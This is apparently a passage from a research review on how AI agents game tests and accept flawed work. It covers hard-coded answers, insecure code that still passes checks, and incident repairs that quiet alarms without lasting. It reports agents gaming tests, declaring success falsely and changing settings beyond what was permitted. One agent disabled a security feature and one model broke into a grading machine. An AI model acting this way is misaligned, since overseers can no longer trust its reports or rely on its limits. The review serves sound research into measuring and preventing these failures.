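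What agents do also depends on the model. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to break the rule after seeing an accepted shortcut. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see one.

Models differed just as sharply when a teammate only talked about a shortcut. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 1,260 agents coding tasks with one contradictory test. Agents gamed the test in 66.2 percent of runs when a scripted teammate announced in a shared chat that it had stored the expected answer, 55.7 percent when the teammate announced that it had left the test failing and reported it, and 62.9 percent when the teammate said nothing.

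The overall differences were small, but they varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the most, gaming 78.3 percent of runs with a silent teammate, 98.3 percent after the admission and 45.0 percent after the honest message. Two Claude models never gamed the test, and they told the user about the teammate's shortcut in most of their reports. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed every run without reading the message. In 86 percent of its runs, it wrote the expected answer into its code before first running the tests, so a teammate could not have influenced that decision.

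The high rates are partly due to the instructions. Ozer and colleagues told agents that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed and that three earlier attempts had failed. The instructions banned changes to the test file, but not special cases in the code. An agent that hard-coded the answer contradicted the written specification but, unlike the agents in Vaid's experiments, broke no explicit rule against hard-coding.

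Shortcuts can also spread between agents when the task has an honest solution. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they often passed tests without solving the problem. They then gave other agents samples of one model's passing work as examples for new problems. Claude Opus 4.7 gamed 51.5 percent of its submissions when given three examples and 84.9 percent when given ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent.

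This reverses the order that Vaid found between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A change between Claude versions may be part of the explanation, since the later Claude Opus 5 had a gaming rate of 15 to 17 percent in the same test. The form of the examples also mattered. When they came from a second trained model, whose shortcuts looked less like ordinary project files, Opus 4.7 copied them in only 15 to 19 percent of submissions. GPT-5.5 also gamed later attempts when its first attempt failed and it received the test results, in 14.5 percent of cases with three examples and 24.9 percent with ten.

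Hu and colleagues also worked out when a shortcut should spread along a chain of agents, each of which learns from the passing work of the one before. Suppose a small fraction x of that work is gamed and each agent sees k examples. The chance of seeing one gamed example is about k × x. Let θ be the probability that an agent produces gamed work after seeing exactly one such example, and u the probability that it solves the problem honestly when it has seen none. The gamed fraction of the next agent's passing work is then about k × x × θ / u, so each step multiplies the fraction by

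R = k × θ / u

The shortcut spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, R is 0.625 when agents solve 80 percent of the problems honestly, but 2 when they solve only 25 percent, because harder problems produce fewer honest passes to dilute the shortcuts. The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Gaming persisted or grew in several chains on hard problems and generally declined on the full set. In Vaid's puzzles, correct code always failed, so the accepted work was almost entirely shortcuts.

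Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, found that agents did not copy this kind of precedent when it appeared in an ordinary code repository. In a small shopping library, two tests agreed on a tax rate of 15 percent, but a third expected a tax-inclusive price of 116 for an item costing 100. In some versions, the repository already contained a special case for another amount, with a comment that a reviewer had approved it. Claude Code, running Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, worked on the library 200 times and never added a special case of its own.

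Mawer proposes that agents learn to game from the rules for accepting work, not from old code. That fits Vaid's finding about the acceptance sentence, but the choice of models could explain Mawer's result equally well. Mawer tested only Claude models, and recent Claude models also did not copy shortcuts in the experiments by Vaid and by Ozer and colleagues, even when a record or a teammate offered one directly. Running GPT-5.6 Luna on Mawer's repository would help distinguish the two explanations.

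The old special case also remained in all 80 of Mawer's runs where it was in the code the agent was working on. Leaving it alone was defensible because the request was only to fix the failing test, but the next developer would still inherit a function that gives the wrong price for one amount.

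## Why does code that works turn out to be insecure?

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be insecure. Suppose a clinic asks an agent for a web page where patients can read their lab results. A functional test, which checks that the program does what it should, logs in as one patient and confirms that the right results appear. If the agent leaves out the check that the results belong to the person asking, the test still passes, but every patient can read everyone else's results. To catch this, a test would have to request another patient's results and check that the program refuses. Few customers would think to ask for such a test, because people who order software rarely specify what it should prevent.

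If the agent's access check is too strict and blocks patients from their own results, the functional test fails and the agent has to revise its work. A failing functional test can therefore push an agent to loosen access, but hardly ever to tighten it.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly available web applications written almost entirely by AI agents and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. They attributed 55.5 percent to security rules that the application needed but the user had not stated, and another 8.4 percent to fixes that removed a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control. They inferred these causes from the code, its comments and the project history, which are better evidence of how a flaw arose than of what the agent was trying to do.

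### Features that people first wrote insecurely

Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and accepting an agent's code with little or no inspection. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects, to measure how secure such code is. Each task asks for a feature that human developers once wrote insecurely and later patched. To make each task, the researchers took the project as it stood before the patch, had one model delete the feature, and had another write a request describing only what the feature should do.

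Two sets of hidden tests grade the result. The functional tests, 67 per task on average, come from the project before the patch. The security tests, 3.5 per task on average, come from the patch, and the researchers rewrote any that required one particular implementation. They kept a task only if the original feature passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the patched feature passed both. The human developers' original versions would therefore score 100 percent for function and 0 percent for security.

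In the original experiments, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet had the best functional score, passing the functional tests on 57.0 percent of tasks, but it passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8 percent. One of its failures was a password check in Django, the web framework. The agent's version gave the right answers, but sometimes so quickly that the response time revealed whether a username existed. The patched version does extra work to keep the response time nearly constant. Both versions would pass a functional test that checks only the answer.

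Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs newer agents on SusVibes tasks. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the company's results from September 2026, and the table shows them beside the original result. The last column gives the share of working solutions that were secure.

| Harness and model | Passed functional tests (%) | Passed both sets (%) | Secure share of working solutions (%) |
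|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (original study) | 57.0 | 11.8 | 20.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 29.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 43.9 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 42.9 |

The original row is only roughly comparable, because Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests require details nobody could guess. It also gives no credit for solutions it judges the agent copied or recalled from the known fix. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that without this second rule, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4 percent on security, ahead of Fable 5.1's 41.3 percent.

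Security has improved, but 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions still had the flaw. Functional scores are also a poor guide to security. In an earlier edition of the same leaderboard, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the Cursor editor passed the functional tests on 84.9 percent of tasks whether it used GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. It passed both the functional and security tests on 24.0 percent of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 11.2 percent with Opus 4.6.

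### What a reminder can fix

The SusVibes agents had already received a general reminder to consider security, so the 11.8 percent includes any effect it had. Zhao, Wang and colleagues then tried two stronger interventions with the same agent. In one, the agent first chose the likely risks from a list of weakness types. In the other, the researchers told the agent which type the task involved.

When the agent chose the risk types itself, its secure solutions rose from 22 to 27 of the 186 tasks, but its working solutions fell from 106 to 93. When it was told the type, 28 solutions were secure and 103 worked. The agent attempted each task only once, so gains of five or six tasks are weak evidence of any improvement. When choosing for itself, the agent often missed the right type, even though it selected about seven per task and a task usually had only one.

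A reminder about security helped much more in a newer experiment. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages, with instructions that never mentioned security. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks, but that code was also secure for only 16.4 to 25.1 percent of the tasks. The researchers then reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for an implementation "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of tasks for which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure, working code rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, while the share for which its code worked fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models' secure shares rose by about 16 points each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 1 point.

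These results don't contradict SusVibes, whose agents had a general reminder from the start. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of adding one, and they used more capable models.

Agents secured their code more often against some kinds of flaw than others. Without the reminder, they succeeded in 34.3 percent of attempts on memory-safety tasks, where the program must check, for example, that it stays within the memory set aside for it. They succeeded in only 0.7 percent of attempts where the program had to withhold information, and success rates on these tasks remained among the lowest even with the reminder. A careful programmer adds memory-safety checks without thinking about attackers, but deciding what to withhold requires knowing who will use the program and what each person may see, which the code alone doesn't show. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents secure code as a side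 effect of writing it well.

The need for a wider policy doesn't fully explain why models avoid some flaws more often than others. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports an October 2026 test in which the security company Veracode had 18 models write code without security instructions. The models avoided SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database command, 83.7 percent of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which a user's input runs as code in someone else's browser, only 18 percent of the time. Programmers can often prevent either flaw with a small change where the input is used, without a wider policy.

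### What agents do when they get it right

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes in the same harness and compared their transcripts for three behaviours: planning for a security risk, writing a protection against it and testing that protection. On tasks where both models produced working code, Qwen, the less secure of the two, was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risk. Wang and colleagues found that less secure agents like Qwen tended to stop once the functional tests passed.

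The difference between models could reflect general ability, so the researchers also compared Sol's secure solutions with its insecure ones. They used phi, a correlation for two yes-or-no facts that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. Across 166 working solutions, passing the security tests correlated at 0.285 with planning for the risk those tests covered, 0.469 with writing a protection against it and 0.199 with testing for it. For example, if half of the solutions had a relevant protection and half were secure, a phi of 0.469 would mean that 73 percent of those with the protection were secure, compared with 27 percent of those without.

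Writing a protection is almost certain to be strongly associated with passing the security test, because a solution that contains a protection against the tested flaw should usually pass. The planning figure is more informative because planning comes before the code. All of these figures are associations, and some tasks may make both the risk and its remedy easier to see. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled its own behaviours, although the pass that judged relevance did not see the security results.

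When Wang and colleagues counted any security test, whether or not it concerned the hidden flaw, testing correlated negatively with passing (−0.194). They caution that this doesn't show that irrelevant tests do harm, since agents may test more on harder tasks. Still, a transcript full of security checks doesn't guarantee that the agent tested for the hidden flaw.

### Training an agent to look for the risk

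Wang and colleagues then tried to train these habits into Qwen. They first fine-tuned it on 1,648 successful examples from another model. Most showed ordinary or security-focused coding, but 95 showed how to identify the risks in a request, and 110 showed how to write a test that distinguishes a vulnerable program from a fixed one. Qwen produced fewer secure solutions when trained on a set of similar size without these two kinds of example.

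They followed this with one of two further methods. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score above the group's average. An attempt scored 1 if it passed both sets of tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests and −0.5 if it failed those. Attempts without a usable code change scored lower still. Each attempt's influence on training depended on its advantage:

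advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If a secure attempt scores 1, two attempts that work but are insecure score 0.5 each, and a fourth scores −0.5, the average is 0.375. The secure attempt's advantage (its score minus the average) is then 0.625, five times the 0.125 of the two insecure ones. If only the functional tests counted, all three would have the same advantage, and training could not favour the secure one.

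The second method can teach the model something even when none of its attempts are secure. The model first writes a solution without security hints. A copy of the model then reads the same solution along with detailed hints, and training moves the original's word-by-word predictions towards the copy's. The aim is for the model to work without the hints as it would with them.

The two methods did best on different tests. Reinforcement learning gave the largest gain on BaxBench, raising the share of secure working solutions by 6.9 points. In this benchmark, agents write the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and functional tests and expert-designed attacks check each result. Hint-based training did best on the 78 SusVibes tasks that involved weakness types absent from training, raising the number of secure working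 solutions from 6 to 15, or by 11.5 points. Every trained version also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary bug fixing, by up to 4.1 points.

The gains were uneven. On a separate set of 100 feature requests in existing projects, Qwen's average security score was 13.3 percent before training, 12.7 percent after fine-tuning and 15.3 percent after hint-based training. Even after the increase from 6 to 15, 63 of the 78 tasks still had no secure working solution.

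Security hints can also make an agent's code less likely to work. Hint-based training lowered the functional score from 62.0 to 60.0 percent on one test set and from 47.7 to 46.8 percent on another. Wang and colleagues think the hints can draw the model's focus to security and away from the requested feature, as may have happened when the SusVibes agent chose its own risks. But these drops are about the size of the variation between runs, and the same training produced the best functional score on the unfamiliar SusVibes tasks. The kind of hint had a clearer effect. Describing the concrete danger in the code at hand helped much more than naming the type of weakness, which barely helped.

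### Infrastructure that deploys without complaint

The same gap appears in infrastructure as code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that edit infrastructure files, create cloud resources and deploy software to live systems. A deployment usually succeeds if the tool can read the file and the cloud provider can create the resources it describes. Neither step checks whether the file grants more access than necessary. An account with too few permissions causes an error straight away, whereas an account with every permission can do what the application needs.

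Li, Grella and colleagues (2025), in *GenSIAC*, define nine recurring weaknesses in infrastructure as code. Each can be present in a deployment that works.

| Weakness | Why the deployment can still succeed |
|---|---|
| Password or key written in the file | The service logs in with it as intended |
| Empty password | The login succeeds |
| Administrator rights by default | They include every permission the job needs |
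| Service open to all network addresses | The application can connect, like everyone else |
| Unencrypted web connection | The data still arrives |
| Outdated cryptographic method | It still produces a result in the expected form |
| Download with no integrity check | The file is usually the right one |
| Comment that reveals a known defect | The tools ignore comments |
| No rule for unexpected input | The usual inputs all have a rule |

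People make these mistakes too. Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found at least one such weakness in 18 to 33 percent of scripts for three common tools. In a test of whether models could recognise the nine types of weakness, GPT-4 scored between 0.549 and 0.592 on F1, a measure that is 1 when a model finds every weakness and raises no false alarms. Code-specialised models scored no higher than 0.303. Fine-tuning one of them, CodeLlama, on examples with security explanations raised its score to between 0.771 and 0.858.

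In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write scripts for 89 scenarios based on insecure files from GitHub. Only 7 percent of the scripts were secure. Adding an instruction to write secure code raised the share to 17 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for Gemini. But the scenarios steered the models towards the weakness, for example by asking for an outdated method of protecting passwords. The low scores therefore show how readily the models carried out unsafe requests, but are weak evidence of how often they would introduce a weakness unprompted. The steering is less of an excuse for the models' failure to warn about the weaknesses. Without the added instruction, 75 percent of GPT-4o's scripts and 56 percent of Gemini's contained a weakness that the model did not mention.

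The models recognised some of these weaknesses when asked to look for them. When asked for a general security review of complete scripts from real projects, GPT-4o found 42 percent of the weaknesses and Gemini found 51 percent. With step-by-step instructions, each found at least 67 percent.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) tested how well seven models write files for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool. One model, WizardCoder-33B, wrote valid files 77.8 percent of the time, but none passed the security scanner Checkov. When Claude Opus 4 was given detailed security instructions, its files passed Checkov 23.1 percent of the time and another scanner, Trivy, 92.5 percent of the time. Results this far apart mean that a figure for "secure" infrastructure depends heavily on the scanner's rules. The models in all three studies are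 also well behind the current ones.

### Is it gaming or omission?

Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, even an honest oversight would count as gaming, so it is more useful to ask whether the agents knew about the flaws. The evidence is mixed.

Some agents recognised that their code was insecure. Deng and colleagues recreated the circumstances in which 70 of the vulnerabilities in their study had arisen and ran agents on the same requests 1,680 times. The flaw returned in 434 runs, and in 90 of those (20.7 percent) the transcript shows that the agent recognised the risk and delivered the code anyway. Wu and colleagues describe similar behaviour in Kimi K3. When its own tests revealed a security problem, the model sometimes found reasons not to fix it, in one case that the test was too strict.

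Agents can also recognise many of these flaws when asked. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) found that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the surrounding code was already insecure. When the agents were later asked to explain their choices, they recognised in 69.9 percent of cases the vulnerability they had introduced. If this is interpreted as specification gaming, the agents had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it because the acceptance check didn't require it. GPT-5.6 Sol's large gain from a single sentence also supports this interpretation.

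The omission reading is based on the other 344 insecure runs, in which Deng and colleagues found no sign that the agent had noticed the risk. An agent may notice a flaw without writing it down, but recognising a flaw when asked about it is much easier than thinking of it while building something else. Human developers first wrote every SusVibes feature with the same kind of flaw, which can be explained without gaming. Most models also did better when reminded about security, which fits this reading. The flaws that remained after a reminder may reflect a lack of skill.

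Other wording had effects that are hard to predict from either reading. Deng and colleagues found that asking for code that was "ready for production", without naming any security rule, cut the rate at which flaws returned from 25.7 to 11.0 percent. A longer request with detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7 percent. In the transcripts, agents seemed to follow the detailed instructions more literally and rely less on their own judgement about security.

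Most of these cases are better described as omission rather than gaming, because few transcripts show the agent knowingly choosing to leave a risk in place. The 90 runs in which the agent named the risk come closest to gaming, but even then it often added a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. A warning in the hand-over message gives the user a chance to act before anyone is harmed, while a code comment is much less useful to someone who never reads the code.

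## Do agents repair live systems or only quiet the alarm?

A broken service can look healthy for a while after a poor repair, just as an insecure configuration file can deploy without an error. Incident response is the work of finding and fixing faults in services that people are using, and companies increasingly propose to give it to agents. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of the on-call engineer, who receives a stream of alerts, many of them redundant or misleading. The engineer has to work out whether there is a real incident, which symptoms belong together and what changed, and then choose whether to undo the change, alter a setting or correct the code. Finally, the engineer has to confirm that the service has recovered.

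An alarm can only partly confirm a repair, because it measures a symptom at one moment. Suppose a database should accept 200 connections, but someone mistyped the limit as 20, and an alarm sounds because customers' requests are failing. Restarting the database drops all open connections, so requests succeed until the 20 places fill up again. Raising the limit in the running database works for longer, but the old limit returns at the next restart unless the agent also corrects the saved configuration. The agent fixes the fault only by correcting both, but all three repairs could pass a check of the alarm one minute later.

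### Checking again after the alarm clears

Some benchmarks accept the first sign of recovery. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, while ITBench passes it if the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a routine that restarts services without any diagnosis can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because the alert clears while the defect remains. SREGym's own benchmark checks whether the planted fault is gone and whether the system is healthy again, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed. A restart alone can't pass these checks, but they don't include a set waiting period or a restart after the repair.

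*InfraBench* checks separately whether a repair works, whether it lasts and whether the agent has cleaned up. Across 18 combinations of harness and model, agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on immediate function, 80.9 percent of those on durability and 38.9 percent of those on cleanup. The checks were spread unevenly across tasks, so the three rates do not describe the same set of repairs. The 162 durability checks came from a different mix of tasks than the 1,395 functional checks, and all the cleanup checks came from two of the benchmark's 12 tasks. The drop from 91.5 to 80.9 percent may therefore partly reflect which tasks had durability checks.

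*InfraBench* traces the following failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success. In a network repair, agents could change the running settings without saving them, so a restart could undo the repair. In a storage system, they could make the system appear healthy while a hidden setting still slowed data recovery. Fifteen of the 18 combinations left hidden settings of this kind in place at least once. On another task, some agents saw a status of "approved" and stopped without checking the security key that the status was supposed to summarise.

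### Twenty tasks on live applications

*Incident-Arena* tests durability on a larger scale. Fu and colleagues planted faults in the chat application described earlier (13 tasks), a business-management system (6 tasks) and an online shop (1 task). Eight tasks have one fault, and twelve have two or three. Simulated users keep the application busy, and in 15 tasks the symptoms appear only under this load. The agent has an hour and can read performance measurements and logs, but its permissions limit what it can change.

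Grading starts when the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of time. A repair has to pass two gates:

- The outcome gate uses the three minutes of traffic after hand-over to measure how many requests succeed, how long they take and how many produce errors. The results must stay within limits that the researchers set by measuring the healthy application.
- The safety gate covers the restart or repeated trigger and the protected data, and also checks that the agent changed only what the task permitted.

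The grading does not use a language model. On every task, a scripted reference repair passed both gates and an agent that did nothing failed. The tasks are therefore probably solvable, and the systems probably do not recover by themselves, although each check was run only once per task.

The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness, running three trials per task at every available reasoning setting, for 3,000 trials in all. The best configuration passed 64.3 percent of its trials according to the paper's abstract, or 65 percent according to the conclusion, which identifies the configuration as GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. Across all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 59 percent of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent, and the two weakest models, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3, passed 26 percent each.

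In 2,129 trials, the service met the traffic, speed and error limits after hand-over, but 990 of those trials failed the safety gate. A grader that checked only live traffic would have passed almost twice as many repairs. On one chat task with two planted faults, all 150 trials passed the outcome gate but only 15 passed the safety gate. A grader that checked only whether the alarm had cleared would presumably have passed at least as many bad repairs, since a cleared alarm is usually weaker evidence than three minutes of healthy traffic.

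### How the repairs failed

A trial can fail in several ways at once. For example, an agent might change a forbidden setting and also leave a fault in place. Fu and colleagues therefore count failures in two ways. The overlapping count includes a failed trial in every class it fits. The exclusive count includes it only in the first class whose rule it meets, with the rules checked in a fixed order.

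| What went wrong | Overlapping count | Exclusive count |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 | 317 |
| The agent changed something outside the permitted list | 448 | about 427 |
| A planted fault, or damage from it, remained | 809 | 170 |
| The repair was in place at hand-over but did not last | 782 | about 517 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 | 466 |
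| Another check failed | not given | about 51 |

The exclusive counts add up to 1,948 failures, but the results of the two gates imply 1,861, so the breakdown is approximate. The figures marked "about" combine the shares that Fu and colleagues report for each model.

The 782 repairs that did not last are the clearest examples of agents postponing a problem. In each, the change was in place when the agent declared success, but it did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the fault's trigger. An operator checking the system at hand-over would have seen the right setting.

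The 448 changes outside the permitted list are harder to interpret. Records exist for 439 of them. In 261 of those, the agent changed a part of the system other than the faulty one, which could cause new trouble elsewhere. In another 57, it changed the right setting but went past the allowed limit. The agents could not see the grader's checks, so some may have crossed a limit they hadn't been told about.

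On tasks with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 trials. It declared the work complete in 549 of the 595, but only 15 passed. When it carried out the whole repair, it passed 53 percent of the time.

*SREGym* offers one explanation for why agents stop halfway. Its 90 problems can include unrelated disturbances, such as a service that crashes and recovers by itself. Clark and colleagues read the transcripts and found that agents always treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for, even when it was one of these disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was pursuing. The share of correct diagnoses fell for every agent when the disturbances were switched on. For Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 72.6 to 62.6 percent.

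Its repair rate hardly changed, however, at 75.6 percent without disturbances and 76.3 percent with them. Agents often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. Depending on the agent, repairs succeeded in 68 to 89 percent of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one. Some agents matched a symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, as a good engineer would. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the agent diagnosed the fault correctly, and the agent's explanation could mislead whoever handles the next incident.

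Agents also tended to look for faults where they could see symptoms. In one *SREGym* problem, a disk intermittently failed to read data. All the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed examining the disk. These agents used Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have surpassed.

### Stopping too soon and carrying on too long

In 1,638 *Incident-Arena* trials, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but 672 of those trials still failed.

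Of the 672, 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some, the repair needed more time to take effect, for example because a service was still restarting. More often, the agent had not cleared damage left by the fault, such as duplicated records or a backlog. Most of these systems never returned to their normal limits during the three minutes of grading, so waiting a little longer before declaring success would not have been enough.

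Another 329 trials failed a safety check, often because the agent had done something besides the correct repair. In 145 trials, it moved a scheduled database maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the limit on database connections but then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for those that continued for ten minutes or more. Task difficulty does not fully explain the difference. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough trials to compare, agents that stopped within two minutes passed more often than those that took at least five, and the average advantage across the tasks was 20 percentage points.

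Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test a repair under load and then leave it alone. This is sensible, but the comparison doesn't show that delay causes failure. An agent can stop once it sees that its repair has restored the service, but has a reason to continue if it still sees errors, so a long delay may be a sign that the repair was already failing.

More reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly. Most of the models have settings that control how much they reason. For the eight models with five such settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty interval for the gain runs from −4.8 to +13.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large.

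The timing of the repairs may explain why extra reasoning has limited value. Agents typically took their first correct action 3.3 minutes into the hour, and usually took the rest soon afterwards. They then needed to know whether the repair would hold under traffic and after a restart, which an agent can learn by watching or testing the system but not by thinking longer about the same evidence. Fu and colleagues found that agents at every setting still declared success once the alarm was quiet.

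This explanation doesn't cover the 45 percent of trials in which the agent never carried out the full repair. More reasoning might have helped in those trials by leading the agent to a second fault. Results did improve by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and fall by 3.1 points on tasks with one, but 20 tasks are too few to establish the difference.

### How many failures were gaming?

The failure counts don't show what an agent was trying to do. The 782 repairs that did not last could include some where the agent forgot to save a setting and others where it knowingly made a temporary repair.

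Fu and colleagues looked for reward hacking separately. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read the transcripts and gave each trial a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Trials scoring at least 0.3 counted as attempts, which included searching for solution files and other questionable behaviour, most of which did not affect the result. Trials scoring at least 0.85 counted as exploits, where the agent devised a strategy to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, such as intentionally substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix. An exploit counted as successful only if the trial also passed both gates, which should be hard with a temporary recovery because the safety gate tests for those.

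Fu and colleagues give the rates for individual models only in a chart, but they found significant numbers of attempts by every model. The rates depend heavily on the judge. Three other models read the same transcripts and produced very different results. The table covers the 2,272 trials that all four judges scored.

| Judge | Honest (%) | Suspicious (%) | Exploit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
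| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6 | 27.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.7 | 65.1 | 3.2 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.121 for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to 0.670 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini. The judges agreed better about which trials were more suspicious, so much of the disagreement was about the threshold for calling a trial suspicious. The study cannot show which judge's threshold was correct. The remaining trials are missing mostly because some judges refused to score them. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own trials.

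Even the strictest judge flagged only 3.2 percent of the 2,272 trials as exploits, or about 73, including any that passed. Both Claude judges flagged none. Most of the failures were therefore not shown to be gaming, and many look like ordinary incomplete or mistaken repairs. However, a judge can miss an intention that the agent never wrote down.

*InfraBench* provides similar evidence. Its audit flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands, of which 22 involved looking for or using the grader's files and 5 were destructive or bypassed a safety control. For example, an agent switched off a security feature across a seven-machine system to get around one faulty profile. The audit kept only positive findings, so unflagged commands weren't necessarily safe.

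In one clear attack on a grader, Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine instead of completing an *Incident-Arena* task. This was an earlier version of the task, and the researchers had accidentally left out some of the requirements for submitting a repair. Fu and colleagues blame the poorly built environment and say they noticed reward hacking in many earlier versions of the tasks, especially where the environment was poorly built.

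### From diagnosis to repair

Agents can also identify a fault correctly and still choose the wrong remedy, with no sign of gaming. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of remedy in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* using R2Act, a set of 302 recorded incidents in a demonstration online shop. A model had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose a recovery action and its target.

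Five models that could retrieve relevant reference material named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of incidents, but proposed a valid recovery in only 36.8 to 60.3 percent. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, its proposed action was invalid in 39.5 to 62.0 percent of cases. The most common error, found in 67.9 percent of invalid plans, was choosing the wrong operation. The models did well when restarting the service or adding copies of it would solve the problem. Restarting a service does not fix a fault in DNS, which translates the service's name into a network address. For DNS faults, the models usually identified the affected service but never proposed a valid repair.

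These figures may exaggerate how often the models' actions would fail in practice. Another 29.7 percent of the invalid plans proposed a plausible operation but broke the rules for a complete plan, and many of the DNS plans left out a required target. When Qi and colleagues ran one model's plans on a live system, all 146 valid ones restored the service. They did not count recoveries from plans already marked invalid, so some of those plans may also have worked.

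The type of fault doesn't always determine the remedy. A fixed rule that was given the correct service and fault type for every incident chose a valid action only 59.9 percent of the time. The best model did about as well on the incidents it had diagnosed correctly, at 60.5 percent.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated systems with human database administrators on 106 faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Over 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed the fault in 32.7 percent, achieved the required outcome in 19.6 percent and did so safely in 12.4 percent. More than a third of the repairs that worked therefore broke a safety constraint. The best automated system repaired 17.9 percent of the faults safely, compared with 93.4 percent for the human administrators, so impossible tasks or an unreasonable grader are unlikely to explain the systems' low scores.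 Two of the eight automated systems used GPT-5.5, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Faults in a real service may also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, about sixty faults hit an application over an hour, with an average of about six active at once. The benchmark calls the agent every two minutes. To get credit for a repair, the agent must act on an affected service while the fault is still active. The symptom must then clear and stay clear. If no symptom appeared, the grader must instead verify that the agent corrected the faulty component.

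The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, earning most of its points for grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults. As faults accumulated, one agent went from filing about 4 incident reports each time it was called to more than 35, while repair actions remained rare for every method.

Time limits explain part of this result. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, and agents often needed about three minutes to detect one. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't work. It reached the correct remedy two minutes before the fault disappeared, too late to get credit. Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on a budget of less than $8 per run, so the strongest current models might do better.

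### Acting beyond a vague request

An operator's request may also not specify what the agent is allowed to change. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 routine operations tasks, such as rolling back a release or silencing a known alert, and worded each one in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and whether a mistake would affect a shared production system. The correct action for each task stayed the same across wordings, and the agents could run commands without asking for approval.

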